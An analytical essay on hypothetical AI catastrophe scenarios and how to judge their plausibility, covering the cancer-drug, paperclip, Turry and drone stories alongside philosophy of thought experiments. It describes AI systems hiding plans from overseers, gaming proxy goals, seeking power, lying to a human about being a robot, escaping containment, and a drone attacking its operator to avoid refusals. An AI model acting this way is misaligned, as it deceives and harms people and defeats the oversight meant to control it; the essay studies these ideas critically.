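# Hypothetical AI catastrophe scenarios: what they show and how to judge their plausibility

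## The cancer-drug story and other examples of AI catastrophe

A hypothetical AI catastrophe scenario is an invented account of how an artificial intelligence system could do enormous harm, usually while carrying out a task its makers gave it in good faith. Writers have told such stories since at least 1960, because the danger they describe has no historical example. Many of the stories end in an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

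One of these stories, about a cancer drug, comes from Robert Wiblin's *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), an article for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. A pharmaceutical company uses machine learning to invent and test new compounds. As the software improves, humans slow the work down, and their ideas are mostly worse than the machine's. So the owners let the system design and run more and more of its own experiments. Eventually they set it the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer", and it comes up with a compound that does very well in early tests. Over several years, everybody starts taking the drug to prevent cancer. Then a molecular clock inside the compound makes it produce a powerful toxin, which kills everyone with even a trace of the compound in their body.

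The system included the toxin deliberately. It had found that the most effective way to bring cancer rates to zero was to kill people before they grew old enough to get cancer. It had also predicted that this would work only if nearly everyone took the drug, so it combined the toxin with something that did help, to give people a reason to take it.

Wiblin called this "a highly simplified example of the concern". He was worried about unintended consequences of this kind, which he thought turn up for almost any goal that researchers have considered giving to a very intelligent machine. He also took from the story that a capable system will often hide what it is doing if that makes humans less likely to interfere. On the same page, 80,000 Hours put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1 and 10%, but this was not an estimate of how likely the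 drug story was.

Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence* attributes a shorter version of the story to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In this version, which has no delay or hidden timer, people ask an AI to cure cancer, and it promises a medicine that will destroy the cancer cells within hours. The medicine does so, but it also kills the patients, because killing the host is the simplest way to get rid of the cancer.

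### Kaufman's list and his complaint

In July 2017 the blogger Jeff Kaufman included the drug story in a small collection, *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*. People who doubted that AI risk deserved priority kept asking him for an example, but all the ones he had seen struck him as "kind of silly", and none had made him think "yes, I see how that could happen".

A *superintelligence* is a system far more capable than humans in virtually every domain. A pocket calculator is not one, because it beats people only at tasks such as long division. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) excludes the chess computer Deep Blue for the same reason. He also excludes the scientific community, which can do things no single scientist can, because nobody can hold a conversation with it.

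Besides the cancer-drug story, Kaufman lists four others. One, from Bostrom, is about a machine that turns first the Earth and then ever more of space into paperclip factories. In another, Luke Muehlhauser imagines a superhuman AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The best way to do that is to turn all available resources into computers and get rid of anyone who might interrupt the calculation, such as humans, who can build rival AIs and nuclear bombs.

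The mildest example, which mentions no deaths, comes from Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. A team of researchers asks an advanced system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies, but not with a plan to cover the planet in robotic laboratories that work fast and badly damage the biosphere. Taylor and her colleagues use the example to ask how to build a system that reliably comes up with acceptable plans.

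Tim Urban's story of Turry is the longest and most lurid of these stories. Robotica, a 15-person startup, is training a robot arm called Turry to produce convincing handwritten notes. Turry practises one sentence, "We love our customers", photographs each attempt, and gets a rating of good or bad based on how closely it matches a set of human samples. Its programmed goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it. Turry improves, and then gets better at improving itself. One day it asks for a bigger library of casual English, and the engineers, afraid of their competitors, break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, everyone on Earth chokes to death within a day. Turry then covers the planet in stacks of paper bearing that same sentence and builds probes to do the same elsewhere.

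It bothered Kaufman that all of these stories leave an obvious opening for somebody to ask "why would you" or "why wouldn't you just". He didn't finish the questions, but a critic might ask why you would connect the handwriting robot to the internet, or why you wouldn't just tell the drug system not to kill anybody. He thought critics who can see such an opening are much less willing to engage with the argument behind the story. He also noted that other existential risks don't have this problem, since it is very easy to describe what could happen and how bad it would be. He named none, but an asteroid strike is one example. He ended by asking whether anyone had a better AI story, and suggested that someone who takes the risk seriously should write one.

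According to a footnote, Kaufman had raised the matter with somebody he calls Owen, who later told him that he had talked to 80,000 Hours and that they might replace the drug example.

### How 80,000 Hours explains the risk now

The organisation has since moved far from the drug story. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, its main article on the subject since 2025, opens with an incident from early 2023. An AI system could not solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, so it hired a person through the odd-job service Taskrabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the system replied that it had a vision impairment. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who introduced the article on an online forum, explained that it draws on recent empirical evidence and replaced a 2022 article whose case was mostly theoretical.

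The argument now consists of general claims and does not depend on any one scenario. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. Such systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity, and they could succeed. People might still build them without enough safeguards. A fifth claim, which matters mainly for careers advice, is that work on the problem is neglected and worthwhile. 80,000 Hours admits that "any specific scenario will sound like sci-fi" but denies that this makes it impossible. It then describes one in which companies run hundreds of millions of copies of a single AI worker whose real aims nobody has detected.

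Later material moves further away from invented stories. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) argues that once AI systems do most of the work that drives innovation and production, society may change faster than people can keep control of it. She counts permanent disempowerment as existential alongside extinction, so the catastrophe no longer has to involve everyone dying suddenly. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* cites another real event, in which AI agents escaped containment and hacked a company, and suggests that this may be the most important early warning so far. But 80,000 Hours has also retold a book's invented story about an AI called Sable, changing it to make Sable more like a scaled-up version of current language models.

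These newer explanations rely on a few technical terms, which also make the older stories easier to compare. A *proxy objective* is the measurable target that developers give a system or train it on, as opposed to what they want. Schools use one when they treat exam marks as a measure of learning. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a teacher raises marks by handing out the answers the day before the exam. Usage varies, and 80,000 Hours calls the general problem "specification gaming" and keeps "reward hacking" for a system that exploits the mechanism that delivers its rewards.

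An AI system can also learn the wrong goal when its training signal is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system behaves as intended in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. Suppose a dog's owner always calls it from the back door and gives it a biscuit each time it comes. The owner is rewarding the right behaviour, but the dog may have learned to run to the door rather than to the owner. If so, the mistake will only show when the owner calls from somewhere else, such as a park.

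*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. A yacht racer and a famine-relief worker, for example, can both use money and both need to stay alive. For AI systems, 80,000 Hours lists self-preservation, resistance to having one's goals changed, and power as means that would serve a very wide range of long-term goals. In Muehlhauser's example of an AI that calculates pi, the goal itself doesn't require harming humans. Humans matter to the AI's plan only because they own resources it could use and might interrupt it.

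### Wiener, Minsky and Bostrom

These concerns are much older than 80,000 Hours. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned about machines that do what we ask rather than what we want. His evidence, modest by later standards, was that programs that learned checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

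Wiener next considered nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that somebody would use a learning machine to decide when to launch the weapons. The machine could not learn from real wars, since enough of them to train it would probably have wiped out humanity already. It would have to learn from a war game, whose rules for victory serve as a proxy objective (a term that came after Wiener). If those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine will quite likely find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything the country cares about, including national survival.

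Wiener also gave a more everyday example, which closely resembles the later paperclip story. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this with tales in which magic carries out people's requests literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. The broom interested Wiener mostly because of timing. A machine may work so fast that people do not know when to switch it off until it is too late, even if the switch works.

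Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a mathematical variant in which a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. His suggestion is known through other people's accounts, including a well-known textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Bostrom later expanded it. In the version that GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes, the AI converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

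The paperclip maker takes up only a few lines of Bostrom's 2003 paper. He uses it to show that an artificial mind need not share human motives. Its only goal could be completely arbitrary, and it might resist attempts to change that goal. The scenario in which it turns the Earth into factories appears a few pages later, as one result of a mistake by a well-meaning team of programmers. Bostrom concludes that the overall risk is probably lowest if people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

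People disagree somewhat about what the paperclip example was meant to illustrate. Yudkowsky raised the same idea on a mailing list at about the same time. *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, says many readers took the example to be about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that humans gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to us. That is much closer to goal misgeneralisation than to a badly chosen instruction. Bostrom's wording, in which the programmers make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, would fit either reading.

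### Which authors meant their examples to be realistic

Wiener made the most direct claim about reality, expecting disastrous results "not merely in the world of fairy tales but in the real world". Most of the others were more cautious. Bostrom called his whole paper "a cartoonish sketch", and even Kaufman, who was complaining about silliness, was "pretty sure" that the paperclips were never supposed to be realistic. GiveWell called the paperclip and Riemann stories "highly simplified", the same phrase Wiblin used of the drug story. Muehlhauser's sentence about pi begins with "maybe". The Parkinson's example describes a project that researchers might want to run, but includes no prediction of what a system would do. Urban's story is harder to classify because he gives Turry a company, a budget of rules and a commercial rival, and the passage Kaufman quotes has no disclaimer.

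Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer*, a similar entry on a site for AI safety researchers, explains that paperclips also work well for teaching because nobody is likely to implement such a goal and it carries little emotional weight. Its examples of more emotionally charged goals are curing cancer and winning wars, the latter of which was Wiener's subject.

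## What a hypothetical scenario can prove

Kaufman thought the cancer-drug scenario was silly, while Wiblin had offered it only as a simplified example. Both may be right, because people use invented stories for at least five purposes, and a story that serves one well can be useless for another.

| Use | What the writer is trying to do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Explain a mechanism | Does the story make the mechanism clear? |
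| Counterexample | Refute a general claim, such as "a harmless goal makes a harmless machine" | Does the claim fail in the case described? |
| How-possibly explanation | Show how something could come about, without claiming that it did or will | Is each link consistent with what we know? |
| Threat model | Give designers something to defend against | Does the story represent a class of failures? |
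| Forecast | Predict what will happen | Is it likely? |

Only a forecast has to be likely as told.

### Illustration and intuition pumps

In the drug story, the company wants fewer people to suffer from cancer, but it gives the system a count of cancer cases to reduce, and killing people also lowers that count. Most readers see this at once, so the story works well as an illustration. The molecular clock adds the lesson that a capable system may hide its plans, but it also introduces chemistry that readers can dispute. The shorter version from Giving What We Can, in which the medicine kills the patient along with the cancer, avoids that problem.

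The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories like this "intuition pumps". In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he calls them "persuasion machines" and compares them to Aesop's fables, since each has a moral and leads the audience to feel that the moral must be true. He didn't mean this as an insult, and in *Intuition Pumps* he says that all the great and influential philosophy has been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid".

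Dennett was less generous in his 1980 reply to John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's story, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. Searle concludes that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. Dennett replied, in a passage quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, that an intuition pump is typically "a persuader or pedagogical tool" and seldom a way to discover anything. It helps other people see things your way "once you've seen the truth", so you must already have found the truth some other way. He thought Searle's story was misleading and that Searle relied almost entirely on the intuitions it produced.

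One way to check an intuition pump is to "twiddle the knobs", as Dennett puts it, by changing a detail to see whether the conclusion still seems right. Suppose the pharmaceutical company asks for as many healthy years of life as possible, instead of as few cancers as possible. Killing everyone would then score terribly, so the catastrophe would no longer follow. The intuition therefore depends on the gap between what the company measures and what it wants. Changing the drug to a food additive makes almost no difference, so the intuition doesn't depend on the product being a drug.

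### Counterexamples, and whether thought experiments are arguments

The philosopher of science John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument told as a vivid story. He writes in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002) that thought experiments "perform no epistemic magic", because pure thought can only transform what we already know about the world. So we should believe the outcome of a thought experiment only as far as we would believe the argument without the story. For Norton, thought experiments fail in the same ways as arguments, through a false premise or a bad inference.

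With the story removed, the cancer-drug scenario looks roughly like this:

1. The system carries out whichever available plan lowers the number of cancer cases most.
2. A plan that kills nearly everyone is available to it.
3. No other available plan lowers the number as far, because dead people don't get cancer.
4. Therefore the system carries out a plan that kills nearly everyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If reducing cancer is a harmless goal, the scenario shows that a harmless goal doesn't guarantee a harmless machine. A critic could reply that the goal must have been harmful, but this defines a "harmless goal" as one that no harmful plan serves best. The rule that harmless goals make harmless machines would then be true by definition, and it wouldn't help an engineer work out which goals are harmless.

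What the story can refute depends on the claim. To refute the claim that a harmless goal guarantees a harmless machine, whatever the machine can do, the story's premises only have to be possible together. To refute a claim about machines that companies will build, the premises have to be true of at least one of those machines. Similarly, an imaginary black swan is enough to answer someone who thinks swans are white by definition, but it takes a real one to answer someone who has concluded that all swans are white after seeing thousands of white ones.

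Norton also collects pairs of thought experiments that lead to opposite results. In one pair, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards every second at speed *v*, so the lift is *mv*. Doubling the rotor's radius makes it sweep four times the area. If you also halve its rotation speed, it moves 2*m* of air at *v*/2, so the lift is still *mv*. After infinitely many doublings, you have an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces the same lift. But if you start with a rotor at rest, which produces no lift, and keep doubling its radius, you end up with an infinitely large rotor at rest that produces no lift. Norton concludes that at least one of these arguments has a false premise or a bad step, though it may not be easy to find.

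The drug story also has an opposite, in which the same company sets the same goal and the system finds an excellent preventive drug that harms nobody. Unlike Norton's two rotors, both stories could be true, of different systems, because they differ about which plans the system can find and carry out. One bad case is enough for a counterexample, so the rule about harmless goals is still false even if the good version is possible. But the good version does mean that you can't predict what will happen from the goal alone.

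James Robert Brown, another philosopher of science, thinks that some thought experiments do more than Norton allows. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, he relies mostly on Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If you tie a light musket ball to a heavy cannonball, the pair weighs more than the cannonball alone, so it should fall faster. But the slower musket ball should drag on the cannonball, so the pair should also fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. Aristotle's theory therefore contradicts itself. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed.

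Brown points out that Galileo used no new data. He also argues that the result isn't a truth of logic, because things could have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour, and tying two red things together doesn't make something redder. He concludes that Galileo had a priori knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge that doesn't come from experience. An empiricist could answer that we know from experience that weights add up and colours don't.

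Neither philosopher's view does much to support the drug story. Brown says that only a small number of thought experiments work the way Galileo's does, and he accepts that they can mislead. For example, Lucretius argued that space must be infinite by imagining a spear thrown at its edge, but we now know how space could be finite and have no edge. Galileo also found a contradiction in the view he opposed, whereas the idea of an AI that reduces cancer safely contains no contradiction, so thought alone can't rule it out. The premises about what AI systems can do and how they choose between plans need evidence.

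*Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) takes the objection further and argues that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. The same applies to the numbered argument above. It is valid, but its conclusion is only as well supported as its premises.

### How-possibly explanations

In the 1950s, the dominant account of scientific explanation was Carl Hempel's, which held that explaining an event means showing that it had to happen. William Dray replied that people often ask instead how something could have happened at all. One or two necessary conditions may be enough to answer that question. For example, if a cat is in the garden although the doors were shut all night, an open window explains how it could have got out, even if it doesn't show that the cat had to leave.

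Philosophers, especially philosophers of biology, have since argued about whether this counts as a complete explanation. According to Pearson (2018), David Resnik thought how-possibly explanations were inherently incomplete but useful, because they set an agenda for further research. Pearson's own view is closer to Dray's original one, that they can be complete.

*How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes demonstrating that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A ship in a bottle proves that someone can get a ship into a bottle, but you may not be able to work out how by looking at it. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* similarly distinguishes showing that something doesn't conflict with what we believe from offering a potential account of how it comes about.

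The philosopher R. V. Cooper suggests testing whether a scenario is possible by working through the "what if" questions it raises and adjusting your picture of the world as you go. The scenario is possible if you end up with a consistent model, and impossible if you can't construct one.

The drug story explains quite well how an AI with a benevolent goal could end up killing people, which is one how-possibly question. It explains much less well how a drug could work for years and then suddenly kill everyone with a trace of it in their body. Wiblin mentions a molecular clock but doesn't describe how it would keep time in different bodies or why no chemist would notice it. No step in the story obviously contradicts known chemistry, partly because it contains so little chemistry to check. Cooper's procedure is only as strict as the questions you ask, so a story can look consistent because its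 author skipped the step where it would have failed.

In Resnik's view, the gaps are still useful because they show what to investigate. Someone could ask a toxicologist whether any compound could do what the story requires. A yes would show only that the drug is possible, which is much weaker than showing that it's plausible.

### Threat models

A fire drill may begin with an imaginary fire in the kitchen. The drill isn't a prediction, so it is still useful if the kitchen never catches fire, as long as the same alarms and exits would work for a fire somewhere else.

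*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for researchers who study how people use computers. It asks whether a hypothetical is "tractable", which means that it resembles the real problem in the relevant ways and doesn't make the conclusion trivial. As an example, the paper changes the Chinese Room so that it fails the test. The person in the room now receives a number *n* and looks up the *n*th digit of pi in a book. There is no deeper understanding of that task for the person to lack, so the story no longer has anything to do with whether machines understand. The test doesn't require that anyone could ever build the room. An author can choose a scenario that captures the relevant features "regardless of its likelihood as a possible future".

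In the drug story, the relevant features seem to be that the company gives the system a proxy objective, lets it design and run its own experiments, and sells the product to nearly everyone before anybody has seen the long-term results. Independent trials and a slower rollout would help with this and with many other failures, including honest mistakes by human chemists, whereas screening new medicines for molecular clocks would help with hardly anything beyond this scenario. So the story is a reasonable threat model if designers concentrate on the company's behavior and ignore the toxin. They would still need evidence from real systems to know how common such failures are and how much to spend on preventing them.

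### Forecasts and fictional evidence

Wiblin's drug story would be a bad forecast, though he didn't offer it as one. Yudkowsky explained why stories in general make bad forecasts in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He was tired of people responding to any mention of advanced AI with "Oh, you mean like the Terminator movies". His main objection is that "stories don't use probability distributions". A forecaster can put 30% on one outcome and 20% on another, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to choose one outcome at every step, including the colour of a character's earrings. Readers then treat all those choices as a single idea.

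Yudkowsky illustrates the point with numbers he didn't measure. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. He calls the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, which is like one possibility picked from 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Evidence worth 98 bits would bring the odds to about 1 to 4, and a handful more bits would make the claim nearly certain. So almost all the evidence is needed to find a possibility that deserves attention, and people who start from a film haven't gathered that evidence.

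Yudkowsky thinks people treat a film as an "illustrative historical case" even when they know it is fiction, as if its events had happened on another planet and might happen again here. He once did this himself. Somebody had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç was crippled and had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a person who didn't exist. He says *The Matrix* isn't an example of anything either, because its events never happened.

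Yudkowsky was complaining about Hollywood, but his argument applies equally to stories by people who worry about AI. He notes, following Bostrom, that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The drug story avoids that distortion, since it ends that way, but its author still chose every step to make a point. Kaufman asked for an "example" of superintelligence risk, and in Yudkowsky's strict sense nobody could have given him one in 2017.

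None of this affects the story as a counterexample, where it only has to describe a case that breaks a rule.

### Using the wrong test

Critics often mistakenly dismiss an illustration because it's unlikely. "No regulator would approve that drug" is a good reply to someone who predicts that the drug will kill us, but it doesn't address the point that a count of cancer cases is a bad goal. Kaufman's complaint is better because it was partly about how readers react. If most of them get stuck on "why wouldn't you just", the illustration fails to get its point across, even if the point is sound.

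The opposite mistake is to treat an illustration as a forecast. People seldom do this openly. More often, a writer uses a story to refute the claim that harmless goals always produce harmless machines, then writes as though harmful machines were the usual result. The story shows only that harmless goals can produce harmful machines. The claim that they usually do needs a separate argument, and the story's vivid details can make it easy to miss that nobody has given one.

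Defenders of a scenario often answer criticism of its details by saying that it is only an illustration. A dispute over Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* shows when this answer is fair and when it isn't. Loosemore criticised a group of doomsday stories, including one where an AI that wants to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. One reader replied that the scenarios were "merely illustrative", arguing that you could probably guard against any particular failure, but that there will be many of them and nobody can prevent them all by thinking up exotic disasters.

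That's a fair answer to a critic who has only fixed the drip. But the defender is now claiming that there are many failures of this type, and one story about a drip is very weak support for that. The defender needs a reason to expect many failures, or a record of real ones.

The answer doesn't work against an objection to something that all the stories share. Loosemore argued that they all assume a machine that treats its own conclusions as beyond doubt. He may be wrong, but if he's right, the problem affects all of them, and replacing the dopamine drip with a cancer drug won't help. The reader conceded that Loosemore's argument went beyond these particular disasters.

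Loosemore also complained of a bait-and-switch. The stories are supposed to show that engineers couldn't keep an AI behaving as intended even if they tried. If he proposes a fix and somebody replies that he can't assume programmers would use it, they are now claiming that engineers might not bother. He's right that these are different claims. The second may well be true, but it needs evidence about companies and their incentives. 80,000 Hours now relies on something like it when it argues that people might build dangerous systems without enough safeguards.

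So calling a story "merely illustrative" is an honest defence when the defender can say what it illustrates and has other grounds for believing it. It is an evasion when the defender gives up every detail that critics challenge but keeps using the story to alarm people. The drug story can't support the general claim if no objection to the story could count against that claim.

### The drone that killed its operator

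In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. The Society's summary, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, described it as a "simulated test". In the story, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred option, and when the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), Hamilton said they then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

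The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the Society added a correction explaining that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023). Hamilton still stood by its lesson. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

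Whether he was right depends on how the story is used. It didn't need to happen to serve as an illustration or a counterexample. It is an excellent illustration, and better than the cancer drug in one respect, because the tower shows how closing one loophole can leave another open. It also refutes the claim that a drone ordered to destroy missile sites will necessarily attack only missile sites.

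Writing the story out as an argument, in Norton's way, reveals a gap in it as a how-possibly explanation. If the drone needs a "go" before it can fire, killing the operator or cutting the link leaves it unable to fire. The plan only makes sense if silence counts as permission. The drone must also be able to target its own side, and must have learned that doing so stops the refusals. All of this could be true of a badly designed system, but Hamilton didn't mention it when he told the story.

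Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC in *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* that aircraft designers deal with the kind of problem in the drone story by always including a second computer. They program it by older methods, and it can "pull the plug" when the first one does something strange. This safeguard covers the whole class of failures, since the second computer doesn't need to know what the strange thing will be. Anyone who uses the story as a threat model for such a design has to explain how the drone gets past that computer.

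The correction matters most if the story is used as a forecast. A real simulation could have shown whether training produces this behaviour, how often, and whether a simple change prevents it. People would still have needed to know that nobody had scripted the result, and the BBC reported suggestions that a planned scenario was more likely. But the simulation turned out to be a thought experiment, so somebody had made up the outcome. Ajmani and colleagues warn researchers against replacing interviews with a thought experiment about what people would say, and a thought experiment about what a trained drone would do is likewise no substitute for testing one.

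Yet the Society's correction, as reported in Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, still described the story as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". A thought experiment cannot show that an outcome is likely. Yudkowsky calls this mistake "arguing from imaginary evidence". His example is someone who claims that the pot of gold people would find if they ever reached the rainbow's end proves him right. Hamilton's own wording is more defensible because he only said "plausible", but he still used an experiment that nobody had run to support a claim about how real systems behave.

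The correction didn't reach everybody. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, describes an Instagram video from 2 June, the day of the correction, that presented the story as fact. Anyone who became more worried about AI because they believed a drone had done this in a test no longer has that reason for the added worry. But the retraction gives no reason to reject the argument about badly chosen scores, which never depended on the test.

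## The cancer-drug scenario, step by step

Hamilton's drone story depended on a step he never mentioned, which was that the drone could fire without an answer from its operator. The cancer-drug scenario needs at least eight steps:

1. The company sets the goal as reducing the incidence of cancer.
2. The system pursues that number rather than what the company meant by it.
3. It plans over many years and for the whole population.
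4. It foresees that people would object, and conceals the plan.
5. It can design a compound that passes testing and kills later.
6. Drug trials, regulators and other AI systems all miss the danger.
7. Nearly everyone takes the drug.
8. The survivors cannot recover.

The story is one version of a more general argument, in which people give a capable system a measurable target, the plan that best meets the target is terrible for them, and they don't stop it in time. Only some of the eight steps are essential to that argument. Step 2 is essential, because a system that did what the company meant would just look for a good drug. Step 5 could be replaced by any other way of killing people. Step 8 matters only if the claim is that the result would be an existential catastrophe rather than a huge number of deaths.

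### The goal

Drug-design software usually has a much narrower goal than reducing the incidence of cancer. POLYGON, the system described in UC San Diego's *Simulated Chemistry*, starts from the properties researchers want a drug to have, such as the ability to inhibit particular proteins, and generates molecules likely to have them. The researchers used it to generate hundreds of candidates targeting pairs of cancer-related proteins, and made 32 of them in the laboratory. POLYGON's task doesn't include anything about patients, so a patient's death ten years later couldn't improve its results.

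Somebody might still give the broad goal to a more general system. AI executives often talk about curing cancer, and Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI suggesting that AI might work out how with 10 gigawatts of computing power. But the same article notes that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market yet.

Whether killing everyone would achieve the company's goal depends on how the goal is defined. If the company asks for fewer cancer cases, killing everyone achieves this by bringing the count to zero. But epidemiologists usually measure incidence as a rate, the number of new cases divided by the number of people and the length of time. With no people left, that rate is undefined, so extinction wouldn't clearly meet a goal of lowering it. Killing people at 40 would lower both the count and the rate, because cancer is mostly a disease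 of older people.

The general argument requires some gap of this kind between the target and what people want, but the example doesn't have to involve cancer. Wiener's war game and bottle factory examples have the same gap.

### Planning over years

If the company scores the system on cancers during a two-year trial, a toxin that acts in the tenth year adds nothing to the score and might get the drug banned. The toxin helps the system only if the goal covers later years and people outside the trial. But someone who wants to prevent cancer has a good reason to set such a goal, since cancers can take decades to develop.

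Even then, the deadly plan isn't automatically the best one. Imagine a harmless drug that would leave 30 of every 100 cancers. The deadly version contains the same helpful ingredient, so the two do equally well until the toxin acts. After that, the deadly version leaves no cancers if the plan works, and all 100 if somebody discovers the toxin in time and bans the drug. If the chance of discovery is *q*, the deadly version leaves 100*q* cancers on average. A system that cares only about this average will prefer it when *q* is below 30%. In general, if the harmless drug prevents a share *h* of cancers, the system prefers to kill when

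*q* < 1 − *h*.

If the harmless drug prevented 95% of cancers, the system would kill only if the chance of discovery were below 5%. This toy calculation uses invented numbers and leaves out other options, such as selling the harmless drug now and improving it later. But it suggests that greater capability can both lower *q*, because the system can hide a plan better, and raise *h*, because it can find a better harmless drug. The story assumes that the first effect outweighs the second.

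A long planning horizon is essential to any story about a slow, secret plan, but not to the general argument, because some plans do their damage at once. In the version from Giving What We Can, for example, the medicine kills the patients within hours.

### Concealment

To hide its plan, the system has to predict that people would object and control enough of the evidence to keep them from finding out. It gets that control because the company lets it design and run its own experiments. It may not need to fake any results. The drug does prevent cancer, so honest trials would show that it works, and the system only has to leave out one fact.

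Wiblin's narrator knows why the system added the toxin, but nobody in the story finds out in time. If the system had left a readable record of its reasons, the company could have read it before selling the drug. Such a record may be hard to get, because developers still understand little about how their systems work, and the tools meant to explain a system's inner workings sometimes give plausible but misleading explanations (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

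The general argument requires only that people don't stop the AI, and concealment is just one way that could happen. Wiener's enchanted broom hides nothing but works too fast for the boy to stop it. People might also know about a danger and carry on because they would lose too much by stopping.

### Trials and regulators

The cancer drug is meant for healthy people who would take it for years. The closest standard is probably *ICH E1 Population exposure*, an international guideline published by the European Medicines Agency and others. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months to treat non-life-threatening diseases. The version from the US regulator, the FDA, anticipates about 1,500 people taking a new drug before approval, many of them only briefly. It accepts 100 people treated for at least a year as enough.

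If none of those 100 people has a serious reaction, the FDA considers this reasonable assurance that the true rate over one year is no more than 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance that none of the 100 would have a reaction is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. So the test can easily miss a reaction that harms one patient in 200. Larger trials would help with that, but even with 100,000 patients, a two-year trial would find no deaths from a toxin that does nothing for ten years.

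Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, looked at 795 pivotal trials, the ones that matter most to the FDA's decision. For drugs approved in 2015–2017, the median trial treated 467 patients and lasted 24 weeks, up from 277 patients and 11 weeks for drugs approved in 1995–1997.

A trial of a cancer preventative should take much longer, because researchers have to wait for cancers to appear in the people who don't get the drug. In Wiblin's story, "initial tests" show that the compound is highly effective, which would be hard to do quickly unless the tests measured something other than cancer cases. Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of the 2015–2017 trials used a surrogate end point, a biological marker that researchers expect to predict a benefit, and only 23% used a clinical end point such as death or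 hospitalisation. A surrogate end point is itself a proxy objective, so the company could make the same kind of error as its software.

OpenAI puts the average time to complete all of a drug's clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years, so some volunteers could have taken the cancer drug years before it went on sale. If the delay ran from each person's first dose, those volunteers would die first, and their deaths would warn everyone else. In the story, everybody dies at once, so there is no such warning.

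Regulators also keep finding harms after they approve a drug. *How safe are new drugs?* counts 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009. Of these, 22 (4.2%) later left the market, nearly all for safety reasons. Action short of withdrawal is much more common. Among 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster process between 2011 and 2020, 36 later needed a new warning or another safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. The median time to the first such action was 2.2 years.

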